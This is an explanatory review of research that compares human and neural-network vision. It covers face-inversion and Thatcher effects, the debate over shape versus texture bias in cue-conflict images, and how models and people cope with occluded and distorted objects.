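A network can't report that a face looks grotesque. But each of its layers turns an image into a list of numbers, and the distance between two lists shows how differently the layer represents two images. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, used this to define a Thatcher index:

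Thatcher index = (dᵤ − dᵢ) / (dᵤ + dᵢ)

Here dᵤ is the distance between the normal and the altered face when both are upright, and dᵢ is the distance when both are inverted. If the two faces are 30 units apart upright and 20 units apart inverted, the index is (30 − 20) / (30 + 20) = 0.2. An index of 0 means orientation makes no difference. Raw pixels have an index of 0 because rotating both pictures leaves the distance between them unchanged. People find the two faces more different when upright, so their index is positive.

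Because the index is a ratio, distances of 3 and 2 also give 0.2. A network that barely responds to the alteration can therefore score as high as one that responds strongly.

Jacob and colleagues calculated the index for 20 pairs of faces in three networks with similar designs but different training. In the network trained to recognise faces, the index rose from layer to layer and stayed high. In the network trained to classify objects, it was positive in some of the middle and later layers but slightly negative in the last two. The untrained network showed no effect.

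The abstract lists the Thatcher effect among the phenomena that appear after training on objects. However, Jacob and colleagues count a network as having a property only if it is present in the last layer, and the object-trained network does not show the effect there. The human values came from an earlier study with different faces, so they are only a rough guide to whether the effect is as strong in the face-trained network as in humans.

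### Which networks show the inversion effect

Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated the effects of training and network design. They used two network designs, with one version of each trained to identify faces and another trained to classify objects. They retrained only the last layer of each network to label 30 people and 30 cups, then tested it on new pictures, both upright and inverted. Both face-trained networks lost more accuracy on inverted faces than on inverted cups, but neither object-trained network did.

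To show an inversion effect, a network apparently has to learn to tell people apart, not just see upright faces during training. In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gave one object-trained network as much experience with faces as a face-recognition network, but trained it only to detect that a face was present. It showed no inversion effect.

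Most of these experiments used convolutional networks that were already several years old. Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026) found the same pattern in *Holistic Face Processing Emerges Through Contextual Part Enrichment in Face-Trained Vision Transformers*, which included transformers, the design behind current vision-language models. Four face-trained models showed the effect and three others did not. All seven were specialised image models, so the result may not carry over to a general-purpose assistant.

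There is some contrary evidence. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained only the last layer of each of five object-trained networks to tell faces from objects. Accuracy fell by 5 to 8 points on inverted faces, with no comparable loss on inverted objects. But the task was to detect whether a picture contained a face, while the classic effect concerns recognizing whose face it is. The result may also depend on the choice of objects. When cups were the only alternative, the object-trained network that Tian and colleagues examined still labelled 99.7% of inverted faces as people.

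### How the effect grows with training

Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, varied the amount of experience directly. They trained 1,224 copies of one network design on upright photographs of White adults, using between 2 and 1,000 people and between 1 and 300 photographs of each. They then tested how well each network could tell whether two photographs showed the same person, using 3,506 new pairs, upright and inverted.

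Each network's score was its AUC, the probability that it rates a random pair showing the same person as more alike than a random pair showing two different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1.

| Training photographs | AUC lost through inversion |
|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.001 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.006 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.089 |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 0.180 |

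The loss grew because the networks became much better at upright faces while their performance on inverted ones plateaued at a low level. The larger drop here reflects greater skill, not greater fragility. Anyone who compares two models only by how much they lose under a perturbation could easily mistake one for the other, so comparisons should also include the scores in both conditions.

Similarly, children's inversion effect grows with age, mainly because they get better at upright faces. Guy and colleagues conclude that experience is enough to produce the effect in a network, but they do not claim that it is the only cause in people. They mention a man born with his head upside down, who lacks the usual advantage for upright faces. His case suggests that experience plays a role, although the researchers who tested him also credited evolved mechanisms.

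### Why a shared weakness is not a shared mechanism

Suppose one person reads by sounding out letters and another by recognising whole words. Both have only read upright pages, so both will struggle with an upside-down one. Their shared difficulty reflects what they practised and is weak evidence of how either reads.

Networks that Dobs and colleagues trained on inverted faces did better on inverted faces than on upright ones, and a network trained to tell cars apart did worse on inverted cars. The weakness therefore depends on what a network was trained on. If a network shares this weakness with people, that is evidence of a shared mechanism only to the extent that a network with a different mechanism would be unlikely to have it, and so far nearly every network that has learned to tell upright faces apart has it.

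Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham (2024), in *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption that face-like effects for objects*, made a similar argument about human experts. Psychologists on both sides of the debate had assumed that if bird experts show as large an inversion effect for birds as for faces, the same mechanism must handle both. Yovel and colleagues trained one network to identify 30 people and another to identify 30 individual birds, with 100 photographs of each. The two networks showed inversion effects of similar size, each only for the category it had learned, so similar effects can come from separate systems.

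Part of that pattern could be a floor effect, since a face network that is poor at telling upright birds apart has little accuracy to lose. The networks also shared a design and a starting point, so they may do the same kind of computation on different features. But someone who checks a model's verdicts needs to know which features it uses, and the experiment is a clear warning that these can differ between networks with the same design.

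The kinds of mistakes that people and models make can reveal a difference that the size of their drop in accuracy hides. The main face-trained network that Tian and colleagues tested labeled 83% of inverted faces as a cup. People have trouble telling whose face it is when it is upside down, but they can still tell that it is a face.

Tian and colleagues nevertheless see the result as support for an old theory that the human brain's object system takes over when a face is inverted. They cite a patient with impaired object recognition who recognised upright faces normally but was severely impaired with inverted ones. The patient is good evidence for the theory, but the network is weaker evidence, because it had learned only faces before its last layer was retrained and so had no developed object system to take over. In one of its late layers, responses to different cups were very similar (an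 average correlation of 0.94), as were responses to different inverted faces (0.84), while responses to upright faces were distinct (0.27). A simpler explanation is that the network grouped together everything that wasn't an upright face.

People and networks can also be compared more finely, by which objects inversion affects most. *Inversion Effects in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, a 2023 poster, reports a test of ten object categories, chosen because inversion reduced networks' performance on them by different amounts. People showed no significant differences between the categories. But the poster also describes similar response patterns in people and networks, so the mismatch is suggestive at most.

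### The case for face-trained networks as models of people

Dobs and colleagues draw a more positive conclusion from the same kind of evidence. They wanted to know why people have an inversion effect at all. If the effect appears in networks trained to recognise faces but not in networks trained on other tasks, it is probably a consequence of becoming good at face recognition. This is a good argument, and it doesn't require people and networks to work alike inside. The stronger claim that they do work alike needs evidence about how both handle the parts of a face and their arrangement.

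*Distinct Computational Mechanisms Underlie Holistic Processing of Faces and Non-Face Line Patterns* (Akbari and Dobs, 2025) tested people and networks for the composite effect, in which two identical top halves of a face look different when they are joined to different bottom halves. The effect disappears when the halves are out of line. It appeared in 29 people and in a face-trained network, but not in an object-trained one, and inverting the faces disrupted it in the network. Abstract line patterns produced a composite effect of similar size in people. In the networks, however, the line-pattern effect had a different source from the face effect, since it arose at an earlier stage, did not require face training and survived inversion.

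Saha and colleagues altered the nose in a photograph and measured how the network's representation of the neighbouring parts changed. In face-trained transformers, the changes in the neighbouring parts were enough on their own to shift the identity that the network represented, and the influence fell sharply when the face was upside down. This is the best evidence here that some networks process faces holistically in something like the human sense, because it identifies an internal process that inversion disrupts.

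Networks are also sensitive to the spacing of facial features, which many psychologists consider central to human skill with faces. Strehle, Bendiksen and O'Toole (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration*, altered 48 faces by moving the eyes or mouth, or by replacing them with those of another person. In two face-trained networks, moving the features changed the representation more than replacing them did. Moving them also changed the pixels more, but this only partly explains the result, because the differences caused by moving features grew between the pixels and the network's final representation, while those caused by replacing features stayed about the same.

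Strehle and colleagues did not test people or inverted faces, and they judged by eye how large each change should be. Their study therefore shows that the networks are sensitive to spacing, but not that they rely on it as much as people do or lose that sensitivity when a face is inverted.

Face-trained networks are good models of why the inversion effect arises. They are also promising models of how people recognise a face, but this stronger claim is unproven. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021) sets the right standard for it by requiring that people and networks process equivalent features. Matching behaviour often can't establish this, partly because quite different models often make the same predictions about randomly chosen faces, as *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative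 objectives* (2026) points out.

### What does inversion break in people?

All of this assumes that we know how inversion affects the way people see faces, but psychologists still disagree about that. The usual account is that people stop seeing the face as a whole and rely on its separate features instead. Cottrell, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Explanation of the Inverted Face Effect*, object that the features are upside down too, and people have little practice with upside-down eyes and mouths. If viewers relied on the features, it would also be strange that they fail to notice the flipped ones in the Thatcher illusion.

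Their alternative starts from how the eye's image maps onto the first visual area of the cortex, which arranges it roughly by each point's distance from the centre of gaze and its angle around that centre. Rotating a face about the centre of gaze adds the same amount to every angle, so the features slide along this map without turning over. But the map is a flat sheet with edges, and whatever slides off one edge reappears at the opposite one. This disrupts the arrangement of the features while leaving each one intact. Telling two faces apart would therefore become much harder, but telling a face from a chair only slightly so.

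Cottrell and colleagues built this mapping into a network, which recognised 50% of familiar faces when inverted. A standard network was close to chance, which they note is unlike people. The result supports their account but does not show that the mapping causes the human effect. Unfamiliar faces, the kind Yin used, need a further explanation. *Re-Modeling the Inverted Face Effect for Unfamiliar Faces* describes a version of the model that stored noisy copies of new faces and made few errors on either upright or inverted ones.

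If Cottrell and colleagues are right, turning a face upside down disrupts the arrangement of familiar features for a person, but for a standard network it also makes the features themselves unfamiliar. Equal drops in performance would then not be evidence that the two judges rely on the same cue. Splitting the face, as in the deepfake experiment, is a cleaner test because every feature stays the right way up.

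## Images with the shape of one object and the texture of another

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and neural networks images whose shape and texture suggested different answers, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Such an image is called a cue conflict, and the response to it shows which cue the judge relied on. Both cues stay in the image, whereas splitting a face damages one. People mostly went by the shape and answered "cat", while the networks of the time mostly went by the texture and answered "elephant".

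This became one of the most influential findings about how human and machine vision differ. Many later models do not fit it, and since 2025 several teams have argued that the original test was flawed.

### Making and scoring the images

Geirhos and colleagues had first tried removing texture by reducing photographs to black silhouettes or line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these images, but they had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, so the images may have been unfamiliar to them. A cue-conflict image avoids some of this problem because it still has a natural-looking texture, though one taken from a different object.

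The source images were 160 photographs of single objects on a white background and 48 pictures of textures. They covered 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck, with ten photographs and three textures for each. The animal textures were usually patches of skin or fur, while the bottle textures were pictures full of bottles, since many similar objects together look like a pattern. All four networks in the experiment classified every source image correctly.

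An algorithm called style transfer then combined the pictures in pairs. It uses a neural network's responses to represent a picture's shape by which visual features occur where, and its texture by which features tend to occur together anywhere in the picture. The algorithm adjusts a new image step by step until its shape representation matches that of the object picture and its texture representation matches that of the texture picture. This produced 1,280 images, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category and a texture category. The analysis left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

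Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a flash of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is the percentage of shape answers among the answers that match either the shape or the texture. A judge that gives 300 shape answers, 100 texture answers and 800 answers that match neither has a shape bias of 75%, even though the measure ignores two-thirds of its answers.

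### What people and the networks of the 2010s chose

| Judge | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. The group told to ignore the texture answered almost exactly as the first group had. The group told to ignore the shape still showed a substantial shape bias, so people find the preference hard to suppress, and it is not only a result of how they interpreted a vague question.

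The networks' preference for texture came from their training data rather than their design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface texture no longer indicated the category, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. It was also more accurate under nearly every kind of distortion they tried, although blur reduced its accuracy more than before.

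Ordinary photographs give a network less reason to learn whole shapes than repainted ones do. A network that could only combine evidence from 9-by-9-pixel patches had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When it was trained and tested on repainted photographs, the figure was 10%.

### Scores of later models

Much larger models have since scored closer to the human figure. Wolff and colleagues list a shape bias of 60% for a version of OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and 87% for ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion parameters. Imagen, an image generator that researchers have also used as a classifier, scores 99%, slightly above people.

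Methods other than increasing size can also raise a model's shape bias. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on images that were blurred and low in contrast and colour at first, then gradually became clear, roughly as a child's eyesight develops. Its shape bias reached 90% to 94%, depending on the training set, compared with 32% to 34% after ordinary training. Children aged four to six average 88%. The gradual increase in contrast mattered most. On its own it raised the score to 73%, while gradual sharpening, the focus of earlier research, raised it only to 41%.

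Training on language also seems to push models towards shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports such a shift in small image models. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), Paul Gavrikov and several co-authors, including Geirhos, found that vision-language models, which take both images and text, were more shape-biased than the image-processing networks inside them. Questions about shape often produced much the same answers as neutral questions. Questions about texture changed the answers more, though only within limits.

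Figures for the newest general-purpose assistants are scarcer. *BareBones* (2026), which tests how well such models recognise bare shapes, notes that the question had not yet been analysed comprehensively at their scale. The nearest evidence comes from *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026), which tested current open-weight models and a large online sample of people on seven other cue conflicts. In one, the coarse structure of the image came from one object and the fine detail from another. People went by the coarse structure 80% of the time, compared with 42% to 60% for the four models reported alongside them.

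That is only a rough stand-in for shape against texture, since fine detail includes thin outlines as well as surfaces, and people favour coarse structure more when an image is small or far away. Models prompted to go by the coarse structure did so only 57% to 68% of the time, whereas prompts to read text printed over an object worked almost perfectly. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an assistant will use the cue it is told to use. Gavrikov and colleagues found that several of the cues that models often failed to use when prompted were only weakly present in what the image-processing part passed on to the language model.

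A high shape bias doesn't guarantee good shape perception either. Lu and colleagues used a benchmark of images in which the elements of a scene, such as buildings or trees, together form a hidden shape. The standard ResNet-50 found the shape in 9% of images. A ResNet-50 trained on style-transferred photographs found it in 14%, a small gain given that this kind of training nearly quadrupled the shape bias in the original experiment. The network trained on the childhood sequence found it in 36%. Three large assistants from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, found it in 12% to 21%, even though the prompt asked them to look for a shape.

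### Are the two cues clean and equally visible?

The test assumes that each image contains one clean shape and one clean texture, and that a judge could rely on either. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) dispute both assumptions.

The textures also contain shape information. A "bottle texture" made from a crowd of bottles has many bottle outlines, and style transfer preserves some of them along with the colours. Kim and colleagues checked this by comparing which categories models classified well in the style-transfer images, in silhouettes and in line drawings. Success with the supposed shape cue correlated with success on line drawings but not on silhouettes, so it did not reflect the overall form of the object. Success with the supposed texture cue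 was also partly related to success on the shape drawings.

Texture also takes up more of the image than shape does, because style transfer applies it to the background as well as the object. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture in a network that adds up local evidence from the whole image. Geirhos and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection with a control experiment in which texture filled only the object's silhouette, on a white background. People still went by shape, while the networks' preference for texture became weaker. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), which proposes a test with rearranged image parts instead, reports that masking the background texture in the original images also raises networks' shape-bias scores. Background texture therefore accounts for some of the networks' texture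 bias.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that many of the images are hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name the shape and the texture in a sample of them. The participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. They also agreed with one another more about the shapes. Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for groups of raters, was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

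This matters for the human score, because people can't answer with a texture they don't recognise. As a rough calculation, suppose people recognise shapes 78% of the time and textures 42% of the time, independently, and choose at random when they recognise both. They would give the shape answer on 62% of images and the texture answer on 26%, for a shape bias of about 71%. Unrecognised textures could therefore produce a sizeable shape bias in people with no preference, but not one as high as 96%.

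Burgert and colleagues also object that the answer buttons showed each category as a silhouette, so hurried participants who were unsure may have matched the outline in the image to the outline on a button. This is plausible, and the extra groups with different instructions don't rule it out. Their own experiment used words on the buttons but included no images with conflicting cues, so they didn't measure how much the icons had influenced participants' answers.

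### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a judge recognised anything. In Kim and colleagues' example, a model that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that gets 80% and 20% right. The score can also rise because a model gets worse at textures, even if it gets no better at shapes. When Kim and colleagues stored networks' internal numbers less and less precisely, shape bias on the original images rose while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell.

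Felix Wichmann and Wieland Brendel, two of the original authors, accept this point in a paper they wrote with Wolff and others. They note that a model can achieve a high shape bias by sorting a few images by shape and giving nonsense answers for the rest. They still use the measure, alongside accuracy and error consistency. The paper does not address the objections about unclean cues or the icons.

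Kim and colleagues also object to the test's short list of answers. An ImageNet network chooses among 1,000 labels, but the test considers only a few categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list changes its answer from a miss to "cat". Across a range of convolutional networks, they found that the top choice from the full list matched the shape in an average of 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, the averages were 20% and 30%. These figures give a shape bias of 16% with the full list and 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and images.

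However, restricting the list makes the comparison with people fairer. The people had only 16 buttons, and Firestone's principle of putting both judges under the same constraints would give the network 16 options as well. The full list better reflects the network's output in use, so neither list gives the single correct score.

### Preferring a cue and needing it

Even a perfect cue-conflict test would not show how much a judge needs either cue. A judge may follow one cue in a conflict because it is more conspicuous, yet manage without it on ordinary images. This distinction is central to the work of Burgert and colleagues, who measured reliance by removing one kind of information at a time.

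| Cue to suppress | Transformation | Effect on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Patch shuffle | Cuts it into square tiles and rearranges them |
| Shape | Patch rotation | Turns each tile but leaves it in place |
| Texture | Bilateral filter | Smooths surfaces and mostly keeps strong edges |
| Texture | Gaussian blur | Smooths surfaces and edges alike |
| Colour | Greyscale | Removes all colour |
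| Colour | Channel shuffle | Swaps the red, green and blue values |

Twenty people and a dozen networks classified 800 photographs, either intact or altered, from 16 categories. Shuffling the tiles of a 3 by 3 grid mainly disturbed the overall shape, while shuffling the tiles of a 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes. A bilateral filter removed texture. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each judge kept.

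| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

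A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was removed, but only 28% when the images were cut into tiles and shuffled, which breaks up local shapes but leaves the texture within each tile intact. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning parts and short stretches of outline, and that modern training reduces this dependence. CLIP comes closest to people throughout. As with inverted faces, similar losses in accuracy don't show that two judges see in the same way.

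The cues that networks relied on also varied with the subject matter. Networks trained on satellite images lost much more accuracy without texture, and most networks trained on medical images lost a lot of accuracy without colour. Findings about everyday photographs are therefore a poor guide to the cues a model uses on medical images.

Several details weaken the contrast between people and networks. A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category more than half of the total probability. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the network's top choice instead, scores under the 6 by 6 shuffle rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2, which put ConvNeXtV2 almost level with people. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles. Some modern training methods cut pieces out of images, which may have prepared the newer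 networks for this kind of damage.

A deeper problem is that the table's columns aren't comparable with one another. A larger loss under shuffling could mean that a network relies more on shape, or that shuffling destroys more of the image. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the damage. They described every image with a fixed set of hand-designed features and measured how well these separated the categories:

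J = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

Jiang and colleagues blurred images to suppress texture and warped them smoothly to suppress shape, then compared conditions with similar damage. If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy under blur than under warping, which suggests they relied more on texture. Burgert and colleagues had concluded the opposite.

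The complaint is fair, but the remedy depends on the hand-designed features, and damaging those equally may not equally damage whatever features a network uses. Jiang and colleagues also changed the transformations, and a smooth warp keeps neighbouring parts of an object together, whereas shuffled tiles do not. It is still unsettled whether these networks rely more on shape or on texture, and the answer may depend on how researchers damage each.

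Comparing two judges under one transformation is safer, because both receive the same damaged image. When texture was smoothed away, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the standard ResNet-50 lost 20%. Despite the title of Burgert and colleagues' paper, this fits the original claim that such networks depend on texture more than people do. The support is weak, because smoothed photographs were less familiar to the network, and it also lost more than people under every other alteration, as a generally fragile judge would.

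### A replacement test

Kim and colleagues' REFINED-BIAS benchmark presents shape and texture cues in separate images rather than combining them. It has ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten recognised mainly by texture, such as strawberries. For each shape category, software isolates the object, blurs away its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. For each texture category, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains. Each category has 300 source images.

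An image's score for a cue, either shape or texture, depends on where the right label for that cue ranks among all the network's labels. First place scores 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100, and the average over all images is the model's sensitivity to that cue. If the right shape label ranks first, second and fourth on three images, shape sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.58. Dividing shape sensitivity by the sum of the two sensitivities gives the model's preference for shape. Reporting the two sensitivities as well distinguishes a model that is poor at both cues from one that is good at both, even if their preferences are the same.

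People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the original images but 0.49 in the new test, almost exactly balanced between shape and texture. Every tested version of OpenCLIP and of DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, also showed a clear preference for shape in the new test. OpenCLIP's results on the original images were inconsistent.

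To validate REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained in different ways. They expected four kinds of training to increase the preference for shape. REFINED-BIAS detected an increase for all four, while the original images detected one for only two. This is encouraging but slightly circular, because it assumes what each kind of training does to a network.

A more basic limit of REFINED-BIAS as a replacement is that it never puts shape and texture in conflict. It measures how well a model recognises each alone, and a model that is good at both could still follow either when they disagree. The shape and texture tests also use different categories, so an apparent preference for shape may partly reflect that hourglasses are easier to recognise than strawberries. The shapes are shown as white contours on black, the kind of unfamiliar drawing that Geirhos and colleagues had used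 style transfer to avoid. Kim and colleagues chose distinctive categories to reduce this problem, and convolutional networks got 46% of the shapes right, but results were mixed with less distinctive categories. They add that contours may miss three-dimensional form and that traces of shape may survive in the textures.

### Blurring the model's input

Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail and might explain its shape bias of 99%. That score had suggested that learning to generate images, and not just label them, makes a model classify images more like people do. To test the effect of losing detail, the researchers blurred the images given to OpenCLIP, without retraining it, and compared the results with those of people who had seen the sharp versions.

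| | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, sharp images | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Blurring alone closed the whole gap in shape bias and more than half of the gap in error consistency. The blur that worked best left roughly as much detail as people see in an image shown for a fifth of a second. A filter built directly from measurements of human eyesight worked about as well. This supports Firestone's suggestion that some apparent differences in strategy are differences in eyesight, at least for brief glimpses. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing, when people take in finer detail.

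Part of the rise in error consistency may come from how the measure is calculated, since blurring lowered the model's accuracy to the human level. Under heavier blur, shape bias keeps rising because less texture is left to follow, but error consistency falls. A model's shape bias can therefore move closer to the human score while its mistakes become less like those people make.

How a model learns may still matter. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) cite the blurring experiment as a reason to distrust earlier comparisons between generators and classifiers. They trained one network design with eleven different balances between labelling images and modelling what images look like. Shape bias came closest to the human level when training mixed the two.

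The score depends on both the model and the images it receives, which matters to someone checking the model's verdicts. OpenCLIP scores 0.96 only when its input is blurred. On sharp photographs it scores 0.60 and again relies on detail that a person glancing at the image may miss. That detail is useful, since blurring lowered the model's accuracy by 6 points. Wolff and colleagues argue that a machine with superhuman accuracy must use features that people do not. That seems too strong, because a machine could use the same features with fewer lapses, but it is a real possibility wherever a model outperforms its reviewers.

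### What the original claim still supports

The evidence supports the narrow claim that when shape and texture pointed to different categories, people overwhelmingly followed shape, while convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training mostly followed texture. Hard-to-read textures, background texture and the icons probably widened the gap. But the human score is well above the 71% that unreadable textures alone might produce, and people also favoured shape when texture filled only the silhouette.

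Preferring texture in these images does not show that the networks recognise ordinary objects by texture and make little use of shape. The standard ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when local shapes were broken up, even though every tile still contained texture. A preference for texture is also not a general property of neural networks, because the same ResNet-50 design can score from 22% to 94% depending on its training.

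## Covered, distorted and rearranged objects

Objects in everyday scenes often hide parts of one another, which vision researchers call occlusion. People seldom notice it because they perceive partly hidden objects as whole. Someone who looks at a dog behind a fence, for example, sees one dog rather than several strips of fur. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites research that traces this ability to infancy.

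Covering part of an image is also a perturbation test. If a judge's accuracy falls, it may have needed the hidden part, or the covering may have misled it. If accuracy doesn't fall, the judge may have filled in the hidden part, recognised the object from a part that was still visible, or guessed it from the background.

Experiments in the 2010s usually found that people handled covered and otherwise damaged images much better than networks did. That is no longer true in general. The best image models now name heavily covered objects more accurately than people do, so when a person and one of these models disagree about such an image, the person is often wrong.

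### Distortions that models had rarely seen

ImageNet-C, for years the standard test of robustness, adds blur, noise or weather effects to photographs. Models trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures have already seen many blurred and noisy ones, so a good score may only reflect that exposure. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore built a new test, described in *LAION-C*, from six distortions too unusual to appear often online. They applied each at five strengths to photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as birds, chairs and bottles, and tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose assistants from 2024.

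Nineteen people judged 600 images each, or 11,400 in all. Each image stayed on screen for 2.5 seconds, and the participant then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so about six people judged each distortion. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five strengths. Guessing would score 6%. The "best" columns give the highest score for each distortion separately.

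| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | Best model | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 51% | 58% | 54% | 35% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short, bent strokes | 44% | 55% | 58% | 37% |
| Glitch | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 71% | 79% | 78% | 46% |
| Checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53% | 63% | 99% | 84% |
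| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 34% | 40% | 81% | 61% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with scraps of other photographs | 29% | 36% | 53% | 38% |

The best model beat the best person by 35 points on the checkerboard, 41 on the geometric shapes and 18 on the stickers. One person's score on 300 images has a standard error of about 3 points, so these gaps are far too large to be chance. On the other three distortions, the best person and the best model scored within 5 points of each other. They seem about equal on those three, since comparing the best of 58 models with the best of only about six people slightly favors the models.

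The earlier finding still holds for older networks. ResNet-50, which relied on texture in the cue-conflict experiment, averaged 20% across the six distortions, while the average person scored 47%.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did 25 points worse than the average person on the glitched images and 27 points better on those covered with shapes, a pattern that the best-model column doesn't show. This is a crossed double dissociation, so no single scale of robustness can explain both results. The averages over all six distortions don't show the pattern either, because they are close, at 47% for people and 50% for the model.

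### Recognising the object or guessing from its surroundings

Even at the lowest strength, the shapes hid 62% of the object on average and the stickers 66%. At the highest, both hid more than 90%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models recognised many of these objects from the background. For example, sea in the background makes a boat more likely than a chair, even if the boat is almost completely covered.

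This explanation is plausible, but Li and colleagues did not test it. They also suggest that some models benefited from being trained to fill in missing parts of images. Putting the same covered objects on blank or unrelated backgrounds could separate the two explanations, because a model that relied on the surroundings would lose most of its advantage.

A retraining experiment by Li and colleagues shows that the images contained more information than people used. Training a large model on other photographs with the same distortions raised its accuracy from 64% to 90% on the geometric shapes and from 25% to 67% on the stickers. But the experiment doesn't show whether the extra information came from the object or its background.

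Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) found a similar reversal in *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*. They tested 27 people and 24 networks on photographs covered with randomly placed discs, which left between 7% and 100% of the image visible. Several networks outperformed people on the covered images. Most of these were trained on images paired with text, and their advantage was clearest when little of the image was visible. One network trained on more than 100 million images without text also outperformed people.

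Tousi and colleagues say the participants probably made limited use of context because they saw each image for only a fifth of a second. With more time, a person might notice the sea and infer the boat. The short viewing time can't fully explain the result, since the people in Li and colleagues' experiment had more than ten times as long and still did worse than the best models.

#### A covering adds something to the image

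Covering an object adds cues as well as removing them, whereas an ideal selective perturbation would remove one cue and add nothing. In Tousi and colleagues' experiment, networks that had learned from images alone often kept answering "clock" or "bottle", apparently because the covering discs resembled clock faces and bottle tops. Like people, the networks that had learned from text tended to make more sensible mistakes, such as taking a dog for a bear.

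A drop in accuracy could therefore mean that a network relied on the hidden part, or that it was recognising the discs. Its wrong answers help to distinguish these explanations. If the network only lacked information, its mistakes should be spread over many categories, but if it was responding to the discs, they should fall mostly in a few. Repeating the test with coverings of another shape would be a further check.

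In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) found that networks also tend to concentrate their mistakes on a few answers under other kinds of damage. They analysed answers to photographs with 12 distortions, including blur, noise and low contrast, and looked for one-way confusions, as when a judge often calls cats dogs but seldom calls dogs cats. People's confusions were lopsided in more category pairs (71%, against 54% for networks), but the average imbalance in those pairs was smaller (4 percentage points, against 14 for networks).

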